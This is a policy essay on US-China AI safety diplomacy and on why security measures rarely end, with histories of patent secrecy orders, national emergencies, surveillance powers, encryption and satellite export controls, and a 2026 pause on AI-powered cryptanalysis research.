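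In September the United States and China discussed a system for reporting AI incidents that threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes this as an attempt to cooperate despite deep mistrust. At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for such incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

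Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that the two countries would also use the dialogue to share methods of testing AI (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). As of mid-November, public statements did not specify who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

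When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump said they had agreed that guardrails were good (Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)), but at the same gathering he opposed global regulation that could stifle the technology (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

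Bessent announced the most specific result the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that competition between the two countries would not affect this (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither government has explained how the other could check compliance. Checking would be very difficult, because a weapon that waits for human approval can look the same from outside as one that does not, and an operator can change the software in minutes.

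In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Export controls and a chip register both require someone to trace where chips go, so American officials are already gathering some of the knowledge that verification would need. But they collect it to keep China behind. If the Chinese government expects the information to be used that way, it has reason to hide its chips and make more of its own, which would leave larger gaps in a future register.

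### Where the obstacles lie

Secrecy explains why states would resist the most revealing checks. It is an obstacle to a treaty based on the NSA's classified benchmark, and it would make any government reluctant to let foreigners into a data centre that does military work. The arms-control record suggests that negotiators can often get around this by limiting something outsiders can count and choosing a check that reveals little. The resulting agreement covers less, as in 1963, when the test ban left out underground tests.

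The main obstacle to checking large AI projects without revealing their secrets is technical. Nobody has yet shown that a sensor can reliably distinguish training from other work when a capable state is trying to fool it, or built a machine that both American and Chinese engineers trust to rerun training records. Smaller projects pose a more fundamental problem, because better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a state would need to hide.

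Methods that already work go unused for lack of will. Washington and Beijing could already exchange lists of large data centres and photograph the sites from space, but they have not agreed on a limit that the lists would help verify. Security framing matters most here because it makes a pause more tempting to break, as in the game of pausing and racing, and leads officials to demand a higher chance of catching the other side. They may then see a check as worthless even if they would accept it for a commercial agreement.

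The three obstacles also have different remedies. Civilian control of AI safety would make it easier to publish tests and use them in a treaty, but it would not produce a tamper-proof sensor or persuade either president to accept a limit. Engineers from both countries could start work on the sensor before their governments agree to anything. Western and Soviet scientists did something similar in the summer of 1958, when they met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests, months before the diplomats began negotiating. The engineers could do this work within the planned exchange of testing methods.

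## Why issues tend to stay under security treatment

In his March 2025 essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht warned that "securitisation is irreversible". He gave three reasons: some information becomes privileged, some companies use defence contracts to keep out competitors, and the Pentagon gets another budget item to hold on to. In the same passage he softened the claim to say that reversal is "very hard".

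The softer version fits the record better. Issues and powers do sometimes leave security treatment, but much less often than they enter it. Encryption eventually came off the US weapons export list, and the Trump administration has already lifted the export controls it placed on Anthropic's models in June 2026. Leicht's three reasons explain only part of why leaving is less common.

### Secrets that stay secret

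US patents provide unusually good figures on how long official secrecy lasts. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, an agency such as the Navy can tell the Patent Office that publishing an invention would harm national security. The Patent Office must then withhold the patent and issue a secrecy order. Some orders restrict only exports, while the strictest treat the application as classified. An order can cover an invention that a private person or company developed without government support, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*.

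Each order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely by giving notice that the national interest still requires it. An inventor can petition the Patent Office to lift the order, but the office forwards the petition to the defence agency, which decides. The Patent Office expects only about five such petitions a year, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025).

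The figures below come from FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The exit rate is the number of orders rescinded in a year divided by the number in force at the start of that year.

| Fiscal year | In force at start | Imposed | Rescinded | In force at end | Exit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,878 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 | 0.14% |
| 2021 | 5,915 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 | 0% |
| 2022 | 5,976 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 | 0.10% |
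| 2023 | 6,057 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 | 0.45% |
| 2024 | 6,155 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 | 0.65% |

Over the five years, agencies rescinded 81 orders and imposed about eight new ones for each one they rescinded. The five starting totals sum to 29,981, so the average rescission rate was 0.27 per cent a year, or about one order in 370. At that rate, half of today's orders would still be in force in 250 years. The rate was low before 2020 too. Aftergood (2008), in *Invention Secrecy Up Slightly in 2008*, reports 47 orders rescinded that year, or 0.94 per cent, and the figures in FAS (2016) give 0.36 per cent. The total has since reached 6,543, according to the patent attorney Hansen (2026), in *Your patent sucks*.

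These figures show that an expiry date has little effect if the agency that wants the secrecy can extend it alone. This matters for AI because the intelligence agency that runs the classified tests of AI models would also have much influence over when to release the results.

However, the 0.27 per cent is nearly useless as a forecast for AI. Most secrecy orders cover inventions developed with government support, often by contractors. These contractors may not mind the secrecy, which would help explain why so few petition. An AI company that wanted to sell a model would object much sooner. AI companies also protect their models mainly as trade secrets, so the patent rules seldom apply. And the figures do not show how old the rescinded orders were, or how many of the inventions still under orders remain dangerous.

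A low average release rate can also hide a sudden mass release. Gross's *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* describes how the Patent Office put more than 11,000 patent applications under secrecy orders during the Second World War, then rescinded the orders en masse when the war ended. No one could have predicted this from the number of orders rescinded during the war. By 1951, however, nearly 2,400 orders were in force again. Gross also found that companies affected by the wartime orders moved their patenting away from the restricted fields, and that this effect lasted until at least 1960.

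Secrecy can become pointless when the emergency clearly ends, when the secret leaks, or when someone else rediscovers it. Rediscovery is especially likely in AI because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart. If the NSA found that a model could break into a certain kind of network, the finding might stay classified for ten years, but another company could build a model with the same ability within a year.

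### Companies and budgets

Leicht expects security treatment to give established AI developers a *moat*, a barrier that keeps competitors out. They can build close relations with officials and pay for security that a start-up could not afford. He also says the Pentagon makes decisions so slowly that a company with a healthy base of contracts is "set for life". Such companies would have a reason to lobby against any return to civilian control. The federal review framework might already create a small moat, since only participating companies know its details.

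But the same companies also sell to the public, and security reviews can delay those sales. This is partly why the June 2026 order allows 30 days of testing instead of 90. A developer may welcome a defence contract and still resist having the NSA decide when it can release a product. Publishing the rules for entry and opening contracts to competition would make these companies' protection from competitors less valuable.

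The argument about budgets is generally sound, because an agency with staff and equipment for a task has an interest in continuing it. Congress can refuse the money, but this does not always end the work. In 2003 it cut off funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon programme to search large collections of personal data for signs of terrorism. Journalists later reported that parts of it had continued under other names at the NSA, with money from the classified budget. A budget vote is a much weaker check when most legislators cannot see the whole budget.

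The executive order of June 2026 provided no money for AI testing, so there was at first little funding to defend. This is a reason to expect reversal to be easier now than after several years of hiring.

### Evidence and blame

Lene Hansen argues in *Reconstructing desecuritisation* that secrecy can leave the public without the information it would need to ask for a change. Securitization theory emphasizes this problem, but Leicht's list leaves it out.

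A recent example is the dispute over Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on this information, according to Michigan Public (2026), but outsiders cannot check the figure. In March 2026 a special court reportedly approved another year of surveillance in a classified order. The senior Republican and senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee asked the administration to publish the order within 15 days. It had apparently not done so by 22 June, ten days after the law expired, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The public therefore followed the renewal debate without access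 to the court's latest reasoning.

Even officials who have the evidence may prefer to change nothing, because they are more likely to get the blame for relaxing a measure too early than too late. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lifting a secrecy order has a 1 per cent chance of causing 100 units of harm, while keeping it does 5 units of harm to the inventor and the public. Lifting it is better for society, since the expected harm is only 1 unit. But the official who lifts it risks a scandal, while the people who would have benefited from the invention don't know it exists and can't complain, so a cautious official renews the order. The patent figures are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, since the exit rate would be just as low if most of the inventions were still dangerous.

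Officials face more balanced pressure over whether to keep a measure when the public can see its downsides. The national emergency over COVID-19 affected ordinary life, and many people openly wanted it to end. President Biden signed a congressional resolution ending it in April 2023. Most downsides of secret AI testing, such as a warning that never reaches a hospital, would be harder to notice.

### Emergencies that presidents renew

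Routine renewal also keeps measures in place. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents often do so by issuing a short notice. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 emergencies up to 24 June 2026. Presidents had declared or renewed 47 of them within the previous year, and 24 of those 47 were more than ten years old. President Jimmy Carter declared the oldest, which blocks Iranian government property, on 14 November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran.

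Some national emergencies continue after most of their purpose is gone. President George W. Bush declared one in 2003 to protect Iraqi oil money and other property from lawsuits. President Obama ended its main provisions in 2014 but left the emergency in place, and President Trump renewed it in May 2026. Another emergency, declared in 1995 over Iran's oil industry, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late.

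Congress meant the 1976 act to prevent this. Diamond explains in *One Emergency After Another* (2026) that a simple majority in each house could originally end an emergency without the president's agreement. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that such legislative vetoes were unconstitutional. To end an emergency, Congress now needs either the president's signature, which it got for COVID-19, or a two-thirds majority in both houses. In 2019 it voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution.

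Courts often refuse to judge whether an emergency is real, but they sometimes limit what a president can do with one. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under an emergency economic powers law. He ended the tariffs, but the ruling did not end the trade emergency he had declared to justify them, and he renewed it in March.

Presidents have ended many of the other emergencies, often when the situation abroad changed. The emergency over South Africa ended in 1991, as apartheid was collapsing, and the one over Zimbabwe ended in 2024. Some have returned, as when President Obama ended an emergency over Burma in 2016 and President Biden declared a new one in 2021 after the army seized power. AI is already part of this system. In 2023 Biden declared an emergency over American investment in sensitive Chinese technologies, including AI, and President Trump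 renewed it in August 2025.

### Powers that Congress has to renew

An expiry date works better when the people who use a power cannot extend it themselves. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed in 2001, let the FBI obtain business records with an order from the surveillance court. The NSA used it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans, which the public learned only when the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked a court order in 2013. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not permit collection on this scale, and Congress banned such collection a few weeks later. The rest of the expanded power lapsed on 15 March 2020, when the House and Senate could not agree on how to renew it.

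In this case, the leak supplied the missing evidence and the court gave critics legal support. Because the power had an expiry date, it ended when Congress could not agree. But the FBI could still use it for investigations that had begun before the lapse.

Section 702, which had a similar provision, expired on 12 June 2026, but the court's approval from March let the agencies continue the surveillance until March 2027, according to the Brennan Center. Companies cannot easily refuse to help during such a gap. When Yahoo tried in 2008, after an earlier surveillance law had lapsed, the court ordered it to comply. Days before the June lapse, two Republican committee chairmen urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to replace the expiring authority. Opponents of a power may therefore win the vote but see little change for a year, which gives its supporters time to restore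 it.

Powers without an expiry date can outlast their purpose by decades. Congress authorized war against Iraq in 1991 and again in 2002, and repealed both authorizations only in December 2025. American troops had left Iraq in 2011, though some returned in 2014. In 2020 the first Trump administration cited the 2002 authorization to help justify killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad. The 2001 authorization against those responsible for the September 11 attacks is still in force.

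| Power | Who can extend it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Patent secrecy orders | The agency that asked for secrecy | 0.27% rescinded a year, 2020–24 |
| National emergencies | The president | 47 active in June 2026, the oldest from 1979 |
| Section 215 | Congress | Lapsed in 2020, except for existing investigations |
| Section 702 | Congress | Lapsed in June 2026, with surveillance allowed until March 2027 |
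| Iraq war authorizations | No extension needed | Repealed after 34 and 23 years |

Five cases cannot prove that the renewal rule determines whether a power lapses. Congress renewed Sections 215 and 702 several times before they lapsed, so requiring a vote does not guarantee that a power will end. But supporters have to defend the power in public when Congress votes, and they don't when the president or a defence agency only has to issue a notice.

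### Whether security treatment was avoidable

Leicht argued in early 2025 that the United States should avoid securitization because it would be irreversible, and he thought the country still could avoid it. Defence contracts with AI companies were small, and Trump had presented Stargate, a $500 billion private plan to build computing capacity for OpenAI, almost entirely in civilian terms. Leicht also thought that general AI systems had little military value compared with their economic effects, and that Trump's supporters in the technology industry would oppose expensive government involvement.

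The first three of these observations are now out of date. Intelligence officials have leading roles in federal AI policy, and the hacking ability of Claude Mythos has obvious military uses. Leicht allowed for something like this when he wrote that an "external shock" could help national-security interests outweigh the obstacles.

His point about political resistance has held up better. The government has not nationalized any leading AI companies, private investors still fund most of their work, and the review system is officially voluntary. The resistance limited how far security treatment went but did not prevent it.

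Leicht also warned that treating securitization as inevitable helps bring it about. His claim that it is irreversible could also be self-fulfilling. Legislators who expect a security power to be permanent have little reason to insist on an expiry date, and without one the power will probably last longer.

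## Encryption and satellites taken off the weapons export list

In the 1990s the US government took commercial encryption and commercial communications satellites off its list of controlled weapons. Encryption has stayed off, although in 2026 the NSA reportedly got AI companies to stop some research on breaking it. Congress put satellites back on the list within three years, and they stayed there until 2014.

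### The two lists

The *Munitions List* covers defence items such as missiles, tanks and military electronics. The State Department runs it under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. The *Commerce Control List* covers goods with both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools and fast computers, and the Commerce Department runs it under looser rules. Other agencies review export applications under both lists, and for encryption the NSA's opinion usually decided the outcome.

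In 1995, an American company that wanted to sell accounting software with strong encryption to a shipping firm in Brazil had to register with the State Department as an arms manufacturer, because the software was on the Munitions List. It needed a licence for nearly every foreign sale, and often another approval before its engineers could discuss technical details with the customer. It could not ask a court to review the decision to list the software. If the customer had been in China, which was under an arms embargo, the State Department would normally have refused the licence.

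For most goods on the Commerce Control List, whether a seller needs a licence depends on the product, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. The same machine tool might need a licence for Iran and none for Brazil. The seller does not have to register. A foreign manufacturer can usually include a small share of American parts in its product without US approval, whereas a single part from the Munitions List makes the whole product subject to State Department control. An item moved to the Commerce list is therefore still controlled, but it is usually much easier to sell to friendly countries.

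### Professors and the NSA

Until the 1970s, governments did most of the serious work on codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a method that lets two strangers agree on a secret key over an open line. A year later three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised RSA, a practical system built on the same idea. Ordinary people and foreign governments might now use codes that the NSA could not break.

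In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to an engineering society, warning that papers on cryptography at an upcoming conference might violate the arms export rules. The NSA said he had written on his own initiative. The MIT researchers temporarily stopped mailing copies of their paper, and Hellman, on the advice of Stanford's lawyers, presented his students' work himself. The conference went ahead, and the government prosecuted no one.

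The NSA had no more success with patents. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and on a voice scrambler by a group of inventors in Seattle. The inventors went to the press, and the government lifted both orders within months. That year Justice Department lawyers also advised the White House that using the export rules to stop researchers from publishing their own ideas would violate the First Amendment.

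Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, then tried persuasion. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended a voluntary system in which researchers could send papers to the NSA before publication and refuse any changes it requested. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that no restraint was needed. The NSA asked for few changes, and academic cryptography kept growing. The agency had little power left to restrict the ideas, but it could still hold back products through export licences.

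### Short keys, PGP and the Clipper chip

By the early 1990s, companies could easily get permission to export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, broke a message protected by Netscape's 40-bit export browser in eight days, using spare time on his colleagues' machines. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tried about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, a full search takes:

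| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^20 years |

Netscape sold a browser with 128-bit encryption in the United States and one with 40-bit encryption abroad, so foreign customers could see that they were getting the weaker product.

Strong encryption had already left the country without a licence. In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, gave away PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a program for encrypting email, and people soon copied it abroad over the internet. In 1993 federal prosecutors began investigating whether he had illegally exported a munition. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him or giving a reason. Meanwhile MIT's university press had printed the program's source code, the text that programmers write, as a book.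 Anyone could lawfully post the book abroad, even though sending the same text on a disk required a licence.

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip. The NSA had designed it for telephones, with a secret algorithm and an 80-bit key. Each chip also had its own unique key, which would be split between two government agencies, and police with legal authority to tap a call could get both halves and listen. Civil-liberties groups objected to the surveillance, and companies doubted that foreigners would buy a phone the US government could tap. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that users could bypass the police access and keep the encryption. Hardly anyone except the government bought the chip.

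Clipper brought civil-liberties groups and software companies together and turned a little-noticed licensing question into a public argument. The administration kept pursuing the idea behind it, and for several years offered easier exports to companies that promised to build in *key recovery*, a way for police to obtain encryption keys.

### The lawsuit, the report and the transfer

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but the State Department told him he would need a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that requiring a licence to publish it is censorship. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel agreed that code is speech, and in December she ruled that the State Department's licensing of it was unconstitutional.

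Between those rulings, in May 1996, the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, a study Congress had requested. Thirteen of the study committee's sixteen members received security clearances and heard the classified case for the controls. They concluded that the public could debate encryption policy adequately without the classified material, and that the benefits of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages. The committee wanted to relax the export controls gradually, starting by making 56-bit encryption products easy to export, and opposed any ban on encryption within the United States.

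The report addressed the problem of secrecy and evidence that Hansen describes. Before it, officials could tell critics they would think differently if they knew what the NSA knew. After 1996, critics could quote a committee that did know and still wanted looser controls.

On 15 November 1996 President Clinton ordered the transfer of commercial encryption to the Commerce Control List, and the new rules took effect on 30 December. At first they changed little for the software company with the customer in Brazil. It still needed a licence to export strong encryption, unless it limited the key to 56 bits and promised to develop key recovery. Commerce exempted encryption from its usual duty to consider whether foreigners could buy the same products elsewhere, and the Justice Department joined the agencies reviewing applications. Commerce's authority over exports also rested on a national emergency,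 which Clinton had declared in 1994 when the ordinary export statute lapsed.

The administration announced a larger change three years later, in September 1999, and issued the rules on 14 January 2000. After a single technical review, companies could sell retail encryption products with keys of any length to customers in almost every country. People could post encryption source code online if they notified the government. Sales to a few countries, including Iran and North Korea, remained banned.

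### Why the controls gave way

The courts probably mattered less than the fame of the Bernstein case suggests. A federal appeals court upheld Patel's decision in May 1999 but withdrew its opinion that September so a larger panel could rehear the case. Other judges had sided with the government in similar suits. Bernstein also concerned publishing source code and would not have lifted controls on the finished software that companies wanted to sell. The case may explain why the 2000 rules were so generous to source code, since the government had good reason to avoid another loss, but it cannot explain the rest of the changes.

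Industry had more influence. The Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, estimated in 1998 that the controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion over five years. The National Research Council's committee had earlier given a far more cautious estimate of at least a few hundred million dollars a year in lost sales. The gap shows how uncertain the estimates were, but even the lower figure gave companies a reason to lobby. By 1999 more than half the House was sponsoring a bill to relax the controls. If the administration had not acted, Congress might have changed the rules itself.

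The availability of encryption abroad made the companies' case more convincing. A 1999 George Washington University survey found 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries, at least 167 of them with strong algorithms. Not all 805 were good or widely used, and the controls did slow the spread of strong encryption by keeping it out of the standard versions of popular American software. But a determined adversary could get strong encryption elsewhere, so the controls mostly affected people who used whatever came with their computers.

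The growth of internet commerce was probably the main reason the politics changed. In 1991 people who wanted encryption were mainly banks, governments and privacy enthusiasts. By 1999 millions of people were typing credit card numbers into websites, and weak encryption exposed them to thieves. Supporters of strong encryption could now say that it protected the country, which made it hard for officials to present the debate as a choice between security and privacy.

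These causes depended on each other, and one case is not enough to tell how much each contributed. The growth of online trade gave software companies more to lose, for example, and foreign products would have mattered less if demand had been low. The administration also had ways to limit the harm to law enforcement. In September 1999, for example, it proposed $80 million for an FBI centre to help investigators deal with encrypted evidence.

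### What stayed behind

The Commerce Department still controls encryption exports. Exporters have to classify their products and sometimes submit them for review, and the NSA is still involved in the process. Developers who publish source code with non-standard cryptography must notify both agencies.

The NSA found other ways to read messages. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a programme, costing about $250 million a year, that included secretly weakening commercial products. In 2014 NIST withdrew a method for generating random numbers after reports that the NSA had built a back door into it. The FBI still described encryption as a danger. In 2016 it went to court to make Apple help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, then dropped the case when someone else found a way in. The legal controls had largely gone, but many officials still talked about encryption much as they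 had in 1993.

The old rules also did some lasting damage. In 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the weak keys that American companies had built for export. More than a third of the secure websites they scanned were vulnerable, fifteen years after the government had stopped requiring such keys.

### The code-breaking research of 2026

In 2026 AI made *cryptanalysis*, the search for weaknesses in codes, much faster, and at first the results were public. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, describes two attacks that researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakens HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other works on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use.

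In a comment that Willison (2026) reprinted the next day, the cryptographer Matthew Green thought the timing was nearly ideal. The world is replacing its older public-key codes with *post-quantum* ones, designed to withstand quantum computers, and AI could find the bad candidates before anyone has to rely on them.

The NSA was more worried. According to VandeHei, the leading companies told officials that they had not broken widely used encryption but might plausibly be able to with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. On 2 December the NSA publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost more than a fifth of its value.

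News reports then described a pause that had begun well before the warning. A Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had come almost to a standstill in November. The sources said the NSA was also considering three further restrictions:

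- Researchers in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in codes.
- The NSA would see any significant code-breaking results first.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Geo News notes that a government clearance requirement would be the strictest American restriction on cryptography since the 1990s. Under such a requirement, some foreign cryptographers might be unable to read their own classified results.

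On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported them to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, kept their methods secret and added safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They also moved up the replacement of their own vulnerable systems by several years, to the first half of 2027.

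The statement does not mention a request or a pause, but it endorses an argument against pausing that Shafi Goldwasser had made the day before. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports telling the government first about discoveries that threaten systems in use, and delaying publication while people repair those systems. But it separates caution about disclosure from slowing the research itself. Goldwasser argues that people come to trust codes that survive attacks, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. She won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for her work on cryptography. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in the field.

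The timing supports her. According to one of the Reuters sources, Chinese models are only an estimated 90 days or so behind American ones. Even the two companies that found the weaknesses need until the first half of 2027 to replace their own systems, and most organizations will probably take longer. A Chinese laboratory could therefore make the same discovery during a pause, while hospitals and banks are still using the old codes. The case for pausing is stronger if theft is the main danger, because a thief cannot steal a result that nobody has produced. Even then, defenders would not know which systems to fix first.

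The pause may also have been incomplete. VandeHei could not tell whether every company had agreed to it. On 30 November, when its research had supposedly been on hold for weeks, Anthropic published new findings on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some post-quantum codes. It may have done that work earlier, or the pause may have covered only some codes.

According to Barrett, the NSA disputed reports on 8 December that it had asked for a pause, and said it was not slowing AI. Its denial is hard to reconcile with what the Reuters sources said. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also said on a podcast two days earlier that "the government correctly has decided they get to make" decisions about who sees such work and when. His remark suggests that someone in the government had made a decision, though it does not identify the NSA.

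The 2026 episode resembles 1977 more than the export fights of the 1990s. In both cases the dispute was about research, the restraint was informal, and the NSA denied being behind it. But in 1977 the researchers were professors who wanted to publish and could ignore a letter. In 2026 much of the most advanced work happens inside a few companies that find it harder to refuse, because they want federal contracts and quick reviews of their models.

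Commercial pressure is weaker too. Companies in the 1990s lost sales because they could not export strong encryption, while few customers today want to buy a new way of breaking it. Foreign supply is the cause that applies best today. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert quoted in Geo News, expects the restrictions to fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." He also does not trust the NSA to see the results first because, as Wheatley reports, outsiders never know whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge there.

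The 2000 rules on selling encryption have not changed. The return of national-security involvement has so far been institutional, in that the NSA reportedly has a say over research that companies had been running themselves.

### Satellites leave the list and return

American companies dominated the market for communications satellites in the early 1990s, and some of their customers wanted cheap launches on Chinese rockets. A satellite sent to China for launch counted as an export, so the company needed a licence. President George H. W. Bush moved some commercial satellites from the Munitions List to the Commerce list in 1992. President Clinton decided in March 1996 to move nearly all the rest, and the rules followed that autumn.

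By then two launches had failed. In January 1995 a Chinese rocket exploded carrying a satellite built by Hughes, an American company. In February 1996 another crashed near its launch site carrying a satellite built by Space Systems/Loral, killing at least six people. Insurers would not cover more launches until they knew what had gone wrong. Engineers from the American companies helped to investigate, and a review committee led by Loral sent its findings to the Chinese without a licence.

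The main worry was the rockets rather than the satellites. Rockets that launch satellites have much in common with long-range missiles, so advice that makes one more reliable may help the other. The affair became a political scandal when the *New York Times* reported on it in April 1998, partly because Loral's chairman was a major donor to Clinton's party. Investigators found no evidence that he had bought favourable treatment. The House set up a committee under the Republican Christopher Cox, which concluded that the companies had helped China improve its rockets. A group of scholars at Stanford criticized the committee's report for errors and exaggeration. Loral later agreed to a $20 million settlement. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to one of $32 million.

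Congress returned all commercial satellites and their parts to the Munitions List before the Cox committee had finished its work. The change was part of a defence law that Clinton signed on 17 October 1998, despite objecting to this part of it, and it took effect on 15 March 1999. The law also took away the president's power to move satellites off the list again. The committee published its report in May 1999.

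The new rules covered satellites sold to close allies as well as to China. Companies needed approval for technical talks with European customers and insurers, and a foreign satellite with one American part on the list needed US permission before it could be sent to another country. Bigelow Aerospace, a Nevada company, sent a test spacecraft to Russia for launch in 2006 and had to guard the metal stand that came with it, which the company's lawyer compared to a coffee table.

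### The argument over lost sales

The satellite industry blamed the rules for a steep decline. The Aerospace Industries Association, an aerospace and defence trade group, said the American share of satellite exports fell from 73 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005. It also estimated that manufacturers lost $21 billion in revenue between 1999 and 2009. By another often-quoted comparison, the American share of satellite manufacturing fell from 83 per cent in 1999 to 50 per cent in 2008.

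The figures measure different things, and customers order only about two dozen large satellites a year, so a company's share can swing widely from one year to the next. More importantly, none of the figures shows what would have happened under the old rules. Demand collapsed after the telecommunications boom ended around 2000, and European manufacturers were improving anyway with help from their governments.

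There is better evidence that the rules created business for competitors. The rules kept American satellites off Chinese rockets. The French company Alcatel and its successor, Thales Alenia Space, advertised satellites without any controlled American parts, and China launched several of them from 2005. Thales dropped the product in 2013, after the State Department found that an American supplier had wrongly sold it controlled parts as uncontrolled ones. China also learned to build communications satellites for export and launched one for Nigeria in 2007.

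### The law of 2012 and the transfer of 2014

Satellites came off the list again only after defence officials supported the change. In 2010, defence secretary Robert Gates argued that the government was trying to control too many items and should protect the most important ones better. Congress had asked the Defense and State departments to assess the risks, and in April 2012 they reported that most communications satellites and some less capable Earth-observation satellites could move to the Commerce list without harming national security.

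In December 2012 Congress passed a law that gave the president back the power to take satellites off the weapons export list, and President Obama signed it on 2 January 2013. The Commerce and State departments published the new rules in May 2014, and most satellites came off the list on 10 November 2014. Companies could then sell many of them to close allies without an individual licence.

The law still forbids exporting the transferred satellites to China, North Korea or countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism, or launching them from those places. Foreign manufacturers also cannot use the usual allowance for small amounts of American content if the finished satellite is going to China. Military and spy satellites stayed on the Munitions List. Congress removed the controls that were hurting sales to allies but kept the restrictions on China, the concern that had prompted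 the 1998 law.

### Speed, authority and durability

| Exit | How long it took | Who could order it | What stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 19 years from Meyer's letter to the transfer, and 3 more to nearly free sale | The president | Reviews, embargoes and a role for the NSA |
| Satellites, first exit | About 4 years, 1992 to 1996 | The president | Commerce licences and special rules for China |
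| Satellites, second exit | 15 years and 8 months after their return | The president, once Congress had restored the power | A ban on China and controls on military models |

The first two removals from the list show how quickly a president can act when no statute prevents it. After 1998, the president could no longer remove satellites alone, so even though President Obama wanted to, the companies also had to persuade Congress. The law that restored the president's power came fourteen years after the one that took it away.

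Clinton moved both encryption and satellites off the Munitions List in 1996, but only the satellite move was later reversed. A president's power to order such a move therefore does not explain whether it lasts. Satellites were vulnerable to a scandal about a particular enemy, and tighter rules would directly hurt only a few companies. By the time anyone might have wanted to put encryption back on the list, it was in almost every browser, and relisting it would have disrupted shops and banks across the country.

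People with access to secrets also helped get both technologies off the list. The National Research Council's committee heard the NSA's case before recommending looser controls on encryption, and the Defense Department endorsed moving satellites. Neither endorsement was enough on its own, since the administration took more than three years to go beyond the committee's advice on encryption. But the endorsements gave politicians some protection from blame if relaxing the controls went wrong, and politicians could quote them without revealing the secrets behind them.

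## How civilian nuclear science was separated from weapons

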